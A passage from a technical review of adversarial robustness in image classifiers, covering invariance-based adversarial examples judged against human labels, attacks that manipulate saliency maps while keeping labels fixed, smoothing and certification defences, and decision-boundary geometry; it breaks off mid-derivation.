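On DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average confidence over the triangle from 0.68 to 0.59, though confidence on the source photographs was lower too. On CIFAR-10, the confidence of three adversarially trained networks fell by no more than 0.1 from its value on the source image over at least 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% for a normally trained network. But their final images differed from the targets by about 30 brightness steps, compared with 5 for the normal network, so these triangles stopped well short of the other classes.

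Adversarial training changed how the final images looked. Some of the ResNet-50 images contained faint traces of the source, and in the DeiT-S images the traces were clearly visible. The largest change to a single value was around 200 brightness steps, far beyond the training budget of 4, so these aren't ordinary attacks within that budget. Experiments with human labels test more directly whether training against small perturbations makes a network miss real changes.

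### Reach and size

A region can come close to many photographs of other classes without being large. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the "goose" region as star-shaped, with arms extending from a goose photograph towards pictures of perhaps every other class. Moving even slightly past the end of an arm made the confidence collapse. In the normally trained ResNet-50, only about half of each triangle had a confidence within 0.2 of the source's. This fits long arms with large gaps between them better than one solid region, though a triangle is only a two-dimensional slice, and estimating the region's volume requires other measurements.

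The arms would also make the problem hard to fix by training. If the "goose" region extended only towards terriers, extra training on geese and terriers might be enough. But it extends towards so many kinds of picture that there are too many pairs of classes to treat one by one. Adding the final images to the training set would also be slow, because generating them takes 400 iterations, about four times as long as a 100-step PGD attack.

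A good classifier should recognize geese in any light and from any angle, so a large region of images with the same prediction isn't a fault in itself. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images as far as possible from a reference image while keeping one class's logit as steady as they could. They produced the candidates with a generator trained on natural images, which kept the search away from plain noise. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the resulting images were further from the reference than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, and the logit fell by an average of 34%.

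Many of these extreme images still showed the right object in different light or contrast. Other networks and people recognised the class more often in images found using the adversarially trained network than in those found using a normal one. The gap narrowed when the search maximised distance in the network's deep layers instead of in pixels. Adversarial training therefore seems, at least in pixel space, to have given this network class regions that extend far and contain more images that actually show the class.

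## Tests with human labels: when the right answer changes and the prediction does not

A program can check whether a prediction has changed, but reliably checking whether the right answer has changed would require the perfect classifier that researchers are still trying to build. In most experiments with greatly changed images, such as those using Level Set Traversal, researchers judged the results by eye or relied on their closeness to a known photograph. In a stricter test, the attacker may change the picture only by a limited amount, and a group of people then say what it shows.

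### Two kinds of error and an outside judge

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the judge an oracle, $\mathcal{O}$. The oracle gives each image its right label, or the symbol $\bot$ if no label fits. In practice it is a panel of people. If $f(x)$ is the model's prediction and the model classifies the clean image $x$ correctly, the two kinds of adversarial example $x^*$ are:

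| | Prediction | Right label | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $f(x^*) \ne f(x)$ | Assumed unchanged | $\lVert x^*-x\rVert \le \varepsilon$ |
| Invariance-based | $f(x^*) = f(x)$ | $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \ne \mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \ne \bot$ | $\lVert x^*-x\rVert \le \varepsilon$ |

The ordinary definition of an adversarial example assumes that a change within the budget can't alter the right label, so it needs no oracle. Invariance-based examples exist only where that assumption fails.

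The condition on $\bot$ excludes noise. Without the budget, an attacker could trivially succeed by replacing an 8 with any unrelated digit that the model already misreads as an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues set no budget when they defined these examples in 2018.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

Tramèr and colleagues worked with MNIST, whose images have 28 by 28 pixels. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which existing methods could produce networks that resist large perturbations. Their L0 attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, goes as follows:

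1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Rotate each one by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Here it is a 3.
3. Mark every pixel where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range.
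4. Group the marked pixels into clusters.
5. Apply every possible subset of the clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Use a generative model to score how plausible each candidate is as a digit of the new class, and keep the best one.

The last steps matter because many of the differences are superficial. An attacker can turn an 8 into a 3 just by opening the loops on the left, so extra pixels at the bottom of the 3 would waste the budget. Removing such changes halved the number of altered pixels on average.

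The simpler L-infinity attack picks a target digit that suits the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel as far towards the aligned target as the budget allows. The budgets were 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 and 102 brightness steps. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Collecting the human labels does not involve the classifier under test, so the same labels can be used for every model. An altered image that people label differently from the original is therefore only a candidate. It becomes an invariance-based example for a particular model if that model keeps its original prediction.

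### How often people changed their answer

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them clean. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Attack | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0% |
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels changed | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
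| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor did much better than the program, so the automated figures greatly understate how many digits an attacker could change.

The L0 figure is probably a little too high. Tramèr and colleagues count 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107 for only 100 images. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives 48, 34 and 18 in the text but 55% in a table. For the L-infinity attack at 0.3, it gives 14 images in the text and 21% in the table. The lower figures probably count only images that met the 70% rule, while the higher ones count every image for which the most common answer was a new label.

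### Robust networks agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues then ran six networks on the images whose human label had changed. The table shows how often each network's prediction matched the new label. On clean digits, all six matched the human label 99% of the time.

| Network | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier defence, built for L0 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
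| ABS, which compares the image with a generative model of each digit | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS, the same with black-and-white pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. Binary ABS keeps the original label on 60% of digits under ordinary attacks at a budget of 0.4, which is a strength only when people still judge that label correct.

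Some of these percentages are based on very few images. Only 21 images had a new label at the 0.3 budget, so 33% is seven images. The undefended baseline also varies. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity images. That would put it slightly below two of the defended networks on L0 and level with most of them on L-infinity.

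A second experiment avoids most of this problem by holding the architecture fixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as the training budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one on these images. The harm extended to budgets larger than the one used in training, while resistance to ordinary attacks largely did not. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above, yet it classified only 6% of digits correctly under PGD at 0.3.

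Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network certified to keep the dataset's label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The certificate counts that label as correct even after the change. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had changed their answer on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network's disagreements therefore match the images where people saw a new digit, and it almost never followed the change.

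The proof was correct. It guaranteed a constant label over a set of images that included other digits.

### A certified ball with another digit inside

A very small picture is enough to show how this happens. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Suppose it receives this picture of a 1, in which 1 is white and 0 is black:

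$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad x^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.4 and a white pixel can fall no lower than 0.6. Neither crosses 0.5, so every image in the ball has the same black-and-white version and gets the same predicted label. This proves that the classifier is robust at $x$ within this budget.

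The picture $x^*$ is in that ball. It has a grey bar across the top and a slightly brighter stem, so most people would read it as a 7. The classifier removes the bar and outputs "1".

Shifting the stem in the original image $x$ one column to the left still leaves a picture of a 1, but it changes some pixels by 1.0. This 1 is therefore further from $x$ in L-infinity distance than the 7 is.

### Why a badly chosen distance forces the error

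Tramèr and colleagues turn this mismatch into a general argument. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image, all images with the same right label are closer than any image with a different one. For an image $x$ with right label $y$, the smallest change that gives it another right label has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

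Let $x_2$ be the image at that distance with a different label. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, there is also an image $x_1$ with the same label as $x$ that is at least as far away. The defender has to choose a budget $\varepsilon$ within which the prediction must stay constant:

- If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the image $x_1$ lies outside the ball. The network may misclassify it, which is an error of the ordinary kind.
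- If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the image $x_2$ lies inside the ball. The network must give it the label of $x$, which is an invariance-based error.

Requiring a constant label within a large budget forces an error, while requiring it only within a small budget leaves an error possible. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error, but it would fail the standard robustness test at any budget above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, because it would rightly change its answer. The trade-off therefore comes from requiring a constant label within a fixed distance, and doesn't apply to every classifier. A single budget also suits a whole dataset poorly, because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ differs between images. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to attack than others.

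A perfectly aligned distance would remove the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance, someone could store one labelled picture per class and give each new image the label of the closest, which would always be right by the definition of alignment. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

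### How an overly robust network stays accurate

As in Tang and colleagues' three-feature example, a classifier can be accurate while ignoring a feature that matters. Tramèr and colleagues show that such a classifier can also look more robust than a correct one. In their task, the right label is the sign of one feature, $x_1$, which is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. A second feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and has almost nothing to do with the label in general. But the data collectors left out unusual cases, so the sign of $x_2$ matches the label in, say, 99% of the remaining cases.

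A network that uses only $x_2$ is then 99% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its prediction. An attacker can flip the prediction of a network that uses $x_1$ with a change of just over 0.5, but that change also flips the correct label, so the new prediction is right. The network that uses $x_2$ looks better only if we assume the label stays the same.

MNIST has features like $x_2$. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good predictor of an 8 in this dataset, and remains so under changes of 0.4 per pixel, though it would presumably mean little for handwriting in general. The digits are also centred and straightened, so the training set probably contains no pictures like the altered ones, which an overly robust network would misclassify.

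One remedy this suggests is to rotate and shift the training digits as well as perturb them. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, it was harder to make networks robust at large budgets, and the networks' labels matched human labels more often. The networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

### Training on both kinds of example

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* and tried to remove the weakness through training. They generated 500 altered digits with the 2020 algorithm and asked ten people to label them. They tested on 100 of the handmade digits from the 2020 study and 100 PGD images with a budget of 0.3.

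| Training | Clean digits | PGD images | Invariance-based images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
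| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm the trade-off. Adversarial training raised accuracy on PGD images from 0% to 88.9% but lowered accuracy on invariance-based images by 22 percentage points.

Rauter and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't determine the labels correctly. That fits the 2020 results, in which people often still saw the old digit in an automatically altered picture, so a fixed rule for the label was bound to be wrong for many of these pictures. But bad labels can't fully explain the 7.9%, because that is worse than guessing and the other network still scored 92% on clean digits with the same labels. The training may have become unstable, a problem that Rauter and colleagues report for their combined method.

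Training on both kinds together worked better than training on one after the other, mostly because the second stage of sequential training undid much of the resistance to PGD. The gap on invariance-based images, 71% against 67%, is too small to mean much with 100 test images. Combined training beats plain adversarial training only if invariance-based images make up more than 43% of the attacks, and above 90% ordinary training does better still.

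No form of training raised accuracy on invariance-based images above the undefended network's 80%. The combined method recovered part of the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

### Photographs

All these results come from handwritten digits, with budgets around ten times the 8 brightness steps usual for colour images. Only a handful of people decided each label. Forty people judged about 50 altered digits each, which makes some 2,000 judgements over at least 350 pictures, or at most five or six per picture on average.

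Researchers have since collected human labels for altered photographs several times, including in 2025 and 2026. None of the studies below fully meets the 2020 definition, which requires a limited change to the image, a new human label and an unchanged prediction.

The mismatch between pixel distance and human judgement extends beyond digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird looking the same. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment on just-noticeable differences in which no tested pixel norm matched people's judgements well.

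Small changes to a photograph can also change what people see in it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to design changes to photographs of animals. The L2 budget was 30, or about 20 brightness steps per color value if spread evenly. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. About 90% of their answers no longer named the original animal, and when the attack aimed at a particular category, 60% of answers named that category.

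In this experiment the network changed its answer too. People were misled as often as a second network of the same type only when the perturbation was roughly twice as large. So along these directions, the decision boundary of an adversarially trained network was still closer to the photograph than the human boundary was, the reverse of the result with digits. However, the directions came from a network's gradients, so they favour changes that such networks are sensitive to.

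Attacks within the usual budget of 8 brightness steps can also change the right answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong after AutoAttack had altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. By the team's rule, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class, and in 39% of those, most of the people gave the same new answer as the network. The benchmark counts these answers as mistakes, even though the attack had changed what the images showed.

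Any invariance-based examples would have been among the other 7,371 images, to which the network still gave the original image's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also give that label and didn't check. An attack designed to fool the network is also an inefficient way to find images that fool only people.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to train networks whose predictions change when the right answer does. At 16 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, some perturbed frogs begin to look like deer, and forcing the network to label them "frog" lowers its accuracy on clean images. With ordinary adversarial training, that accuracy fell from 81% to 65% when the perturbation limit used in training was doubled from 8 to 16 steps. Their method trains the network to keep its prediction on perturbed images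 that are likely to keep their class. For the rest, the training target is a blend of the network's predictions on the clean image and on a more strongly perturbed one. The method uses the network's own predictions in place of human labels, so the results don't establish that the network agrees with people more often.

Other studies kept the network's response fixed and set no limit on how much the image could change. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activations at a chosen layer as a photograph. They tested ten image networks. When the match was at a late layer, the networks still recognised the photograph's class, but people's accuracy in a 16-way test fell to near chance. People's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern,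 so the images no longer had a class that people could recognise.

In 2025, Tausani and colleagues showed 25 people the images from their search for distant pictures with the same class response. Participants had to choose one of 12 classes and couldn't say they saw nothing, so a wrong choice may have been a guess.

Borji let people answer "cannot tell" in a July 2026 pilot with five people and 260 judgements on CIFAR-10. The attack left a ResNet-18's label unchanged on every image. People recognised 88% of the images at an L2 change of 2.5. At a change of 16, they recognised 8% and answered "cannot tell" for 83%, so most of the images with the larger change belong to $\bot$ under the 2020 definition. People did no better with random noise of the same size, recognising 5%. An adversarially trained network also kept its label on all the attacked images, so this training gave no protection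 against large changes that make images unrecognisable.

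## Experiments that change the explanation and keep the label

Many people who use an image classifier look at the label and also at a saliency map of the pixels that mattered most. In its simplest form, the map is the gradient of the predicted class's score $z_k$ with respect to the pixels, scaled so that the values add up to 1:

$$I_j(x) = \frac{|\partial z_k / \partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial z_k / \partial x_i|}$$

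A pixel gets a high value if a small change in its brightness would change the score a lot compared with other pixels.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call explanations of this kind one of the main interfaces between complex models and their users. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an explanation map to decide where to take a biopsy. A false map could lead the doctor to biopsy the wrong place even if the label "malignant" is correct. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, write that people often treat such maps as a sign that the model is reliable, while standard monitoring checks only the predictions.

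Explanations of the same prediction can differ even without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Changing the map within a budget

In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanations. Its objective is

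$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label,}$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two maps. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest on the clean image. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates importance in a region the attacker has chosen. Each takes 300 small steps in the manner of PGD. From the images produced along the way, the attack returns the one with the largest $D$ that still has the original label.

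Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They attacked three explanation methods: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph; and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image back through the layers. Even random changes of 8 brightness steps left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Attacks limited to changes of the same size altered the explanations far more, and integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods. In one photograph of a truck, the attack moved the explanation's focus to a cloud.

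The overlap figure exaggerates the change a person would notice, because the random changes barely altered the map's overall shape. The shift in the map's centre of mass matched visible change better, and the attack designed to move the centre of mass had the most visible effect.

Some explanations identify influential training examples instead of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked one such method on a network that classifies flowers as roses or sunflowers. After a single attack step with a budget of 8, an average of only two of the original five most influential training pictures remained in the top five.

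### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, let the attacker choose the whole map. If $h(x)$ is the map, $h^t$ the target and $g(x)$ the network's full output, they minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the explanation map towards the target map, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. In one example, the target map read "this explanation was manipulated".

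"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods for the network VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. In most cases, the attack changed a photograph so that its explanation map would match the map of another photograph, so a dog could end up with the explanation of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and every label stayed the same. The vector of class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. The paper sets no limit on the size of the changes to the photographs, but describes them as hardly perceptible.

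This attack, like Jacobsen and colleagues' swapped pictures, cannot be detected from the output alone. The calibration attacks of Obadinma and colleagues did the reverse, changing the confidence but leaving the maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method, almost unchanged.

*eXIAA* (2025), a newer attack, takes a picture of the runner-up class, keeps the pixels that its explanation marks as important, and blends them faintly into the original. Another recent attack, by Babadi and Karimipour, targets CLIP, whose heatmaps show how closely each patch of the image matches a text description. On ImageNet, no class probability moved by more than 0.004. The number of top patches shared before and after the attack, divided by the number in either set, was 0.45 to 0.55, which means that roughly two-thirds of the top patches stayed the same.

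### How a small step turns the gradient

The score does not change along a level set, so its gradient is perpendicular to the level set. If the level set curves sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient, which changes the explanation map but not the score. Level Set Traversal also follows level sets, but over much longer distances.

A two-pixel picture shows this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the pixels' brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be $s = a + 50b^2$ plus a constant. The gradient is $(1, 100b)$, which equals $(1, 0)$ at the original picture, so the map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. The table compares this score with one whose level sets curve a hundred times less.

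| Score | Change in pixels $(a, b)$ | Change in score | Gradient | Importance of second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + 50b^2$ | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0% |
| $a + 50b^2$ | (−0.02, 0.02) | 0 | (1, 2) | 67% |
| $a + 0.5b^2$ | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0% |
| $a + 0.5b^2$ | (−0.0002, 0.02) | 0 | (1, 0.02) | 2% |

A change of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, turns the gradient by 63 degrees on the sharply curved level set and makes the second pixel the more important one. The same change turns the gradient by about 1 degree on the gently curved level set.

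Dombrowski and colleagues prove the general rule in their 2019 work. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $q$ are two images on the same level set, then

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood and $d$ is the distance measured along the level set. In the gentle example both sides are about 0.02. In the sharp one the left side is 1.05 and the bound is 3.0, which rules out nothing, since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

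Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the score's second derivatives, because a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. Their simplest example is a score of the form $g(w^\top x)$, where a step along the signs of $w$ changes the gradient more as the number of pixels grows. But that gradient always points along $w$, so only its length changes, and their scaling of the map removes that change. The level sets of this score are flat, and a large second derivative doesn't guarantee a fragile map unless it bends the level sets.

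High dimension does help the attacker in another way. Changing each of 150,528 values by 8 brightness steps moves the image an L2 distance of about 12. Turning the gradient by 90 degrees over that distance requires an average curvature of only 0.13, compared with 100 at the sharpest point of the two-pixel example.

### The smooth substitute for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each small piece of image space. Its gradient is constant inside a piece and jumps at the edges, so the network's level sets consist of flat facets that meet at kinks. The derivative of the gradient map with respect to the pixels is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which gives an attacker trying to change the map no direction to search in.

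Both groups solved this by replacing each ReLU during the attack with a smooth function, the softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta u}\bigr)$$

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $u=0$. With $\beta = 10$, the slope of the softplus rises gradually, from 0.27 at $u=-0.1$ to 0.73 at $u=0.1$, so the kink affects the attacker's gradient before $u$ reaches 0. A larger $\beta$ makes the softplus follow the ReLU more closely. In their 2019 attacks, Dombrowski and colleagues usually raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 as the attack ran, then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. The attacks worked there too, so the images must have crossed real kinks.

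*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) avoids replacing ReLU with softplus by taking the gradient of the log-probability instead of the logit. The softmax is curved, so the second derivatives are no longer zero. But they still contain no information about ReLU's kinks, and they shrink as the network becomes more confident. For the predicted class, the softmax's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.22 at a confidence of 0.665 and 0.009 at 0.991. On confident predictions, this attack may therefore miss changes that a softplus version would find.

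### Smoothing the map or the network

If curvature causes the problem, reducing it should stabilise the maps. The easiest remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and compute the map from a copy that uses softplus activations, with $\beta$ around 1. In 2019 tests, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps from manipulated images this way. Attacks aimed at the smoothed maps were also less effective than attacks on the original maps.

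Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, changed the training instead. They used softplus units, weight decay to keep the weights small, and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. The table shows the average correlation between a CIFAR-10 picture's maps before and after they added noise with a standard deviation of about 6 brightness steps.

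| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These gains are for random noise, a much weaker test than an attack. LRP, which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules, held up well against noise even on the ordinary network, but the 2019 attack manipulated it along with five other methods.

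In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) used an attack that tries to push the most important pixels out of the top 50. They argue that low curvature isn't enough, because even a tiny change in the gradient's direction can swap the ranks of two pixels of nearly equal importance. Their training method therefore also widens the gap in importance between the top pixels and the rest. The table shows the share of the top 50 pixels that stayed in the top 50 under attack. The MNIST network compares two digits.

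| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 59.0% |
| Weight decay | 64.2% | 59.1% |
| Softplus | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Hessian penalty | 77.1% | 85.2% |
| Wider gaps | 77.7% | 81.6% |
| Hessian penalty and wider gaps | 78.0% | 85.3% |

Weight decay and softplus did little here, although they worked against noise. The Hessian penalty came within a percentage point of the combined method on images, so those results are only weak evidence against relying on curvature alone. The evidence is stronger on three datasets of personal records, where the penalty made the top features slightly less stable than ordinary training did.

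Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a large learning rate can replace the penalty. Large steps steer training away from solutions where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. The researchers showed that, under certain assumptions, this also lowers the curvature with respect to the pixels. Using networks that classified Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they measured how far an attack turns the gradient, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

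| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, turn | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

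For ResNet-50, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The gradient penalty made training about four times slower, while the large learning rate didn't slow it. The vision transformer had little room to improve. These methods often didn't improve its attention maps, which show how strongly the patches of an image influence one another.

The last row shows that the softplus copy of ResNet-50 did no better than guessing in this test. If the original network still supplies the label, accuracy doesn't suffer, but the map then describes the copy rather than the network that chose the label.

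*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) penalises only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during training, which Chen and colleagues found too computationally demanding for images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes maps sharper but can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. It also reports that smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training corrects this.

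Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence that averages the maps from several explanation methods and needs no retraining. In their example, an attack on guided backpropagation left the average of three other methods mostly intact. An attacker who knew about the averaging could presumably target the average.

### A guarantee for individual pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove stability pixel by pixel, for any explanation method:

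1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ to the image and compute the map.
2. Mark each pixel as important if it falls in the top $K$ per cent, and as unimportant otherwise.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark with probability above $\tau = 0.75$. Abstain on the rest.

The mark of a certified pixel can't change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

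$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The sampling leaves a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee covers the map that results from this vote, and the original map can still change.

One study certified 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. In pixel-level maps on ResNet-18, the plain gradient and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score responds, had the most, followed by LRP. Every method had more certified pixels when it explained the network's last spatial layer, which gives a coarser map. But stability alone doesn't make a map useful. The plain gradient's maps at that layer were among the most stable, but they showed a grid pattern that had little to do with where the object was.

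The certified radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.10, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. This is about 120 times smaller than the largest change Ghorbani and colleagues allowed.

### Curvature nearby and distance to the boundary

*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an attack on the saliency map as a move along a contour of the class score, inside one decision region. A successful attack therefore shows that the score's contours bend near the photograph. Its success doesn't depend on how close the decision boundary is.

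In the two-pixel example, suppose the runner-up's score is constant. If it is 0.01 below the predicted class's score, the boundary is 0.01 away, and if it is 0.5 below, the boundary is 0.5 away, but the gradient turns by the same 63 degrees in both cases. By contrast, a linear classifier's maps never change, even for an image that lies almost on the boundary.

The link to the boundary is even weaker for maps computed from a logit, as in the tests of Ghorbani and colleagues. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities and decision boundaries unchanged, but it can completely change the gradient of the winning logit. Some of the curvature these attacks exploit may therefore be unrelated to the network's decisions. Maps computed from log-probabilities don't have this problem.

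Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the directions that change the explanation map and the class score fastest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so this fits the view that the fragility of the map and the fragility of the label are largely separate weaknesses.

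## Direct measurements of decision boundaries

Most conclusions about decision boundaries drawn from attacks are inferred indirectly. Other studies measure boundaries more directly by estimating how far images lie from them, testing how well labels hold up under random noise, or computing images on which two classes tie exactly. Their results help test the idea that decision regions have long, thin arms, as well as Galil and El-Yaniv's description of confidence as distance from the boundary, which they use to explain their attack ACE.

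### Distance is margin divided by slope

In a linear classifier, the logit of class $i$ is $w_i^\top x + b_i$. Suppose the predicted class $y$ leads class $j$ by a margin $m$. A change $\delta$ to the image alters that lead by $(w_y-w_j)^\top\delta$. For a given length, $\delta$ does most damage when it points straight against $w_y-w_j$, and it then reduces the lead by $\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. The shortest change that produces a tie therefore has length

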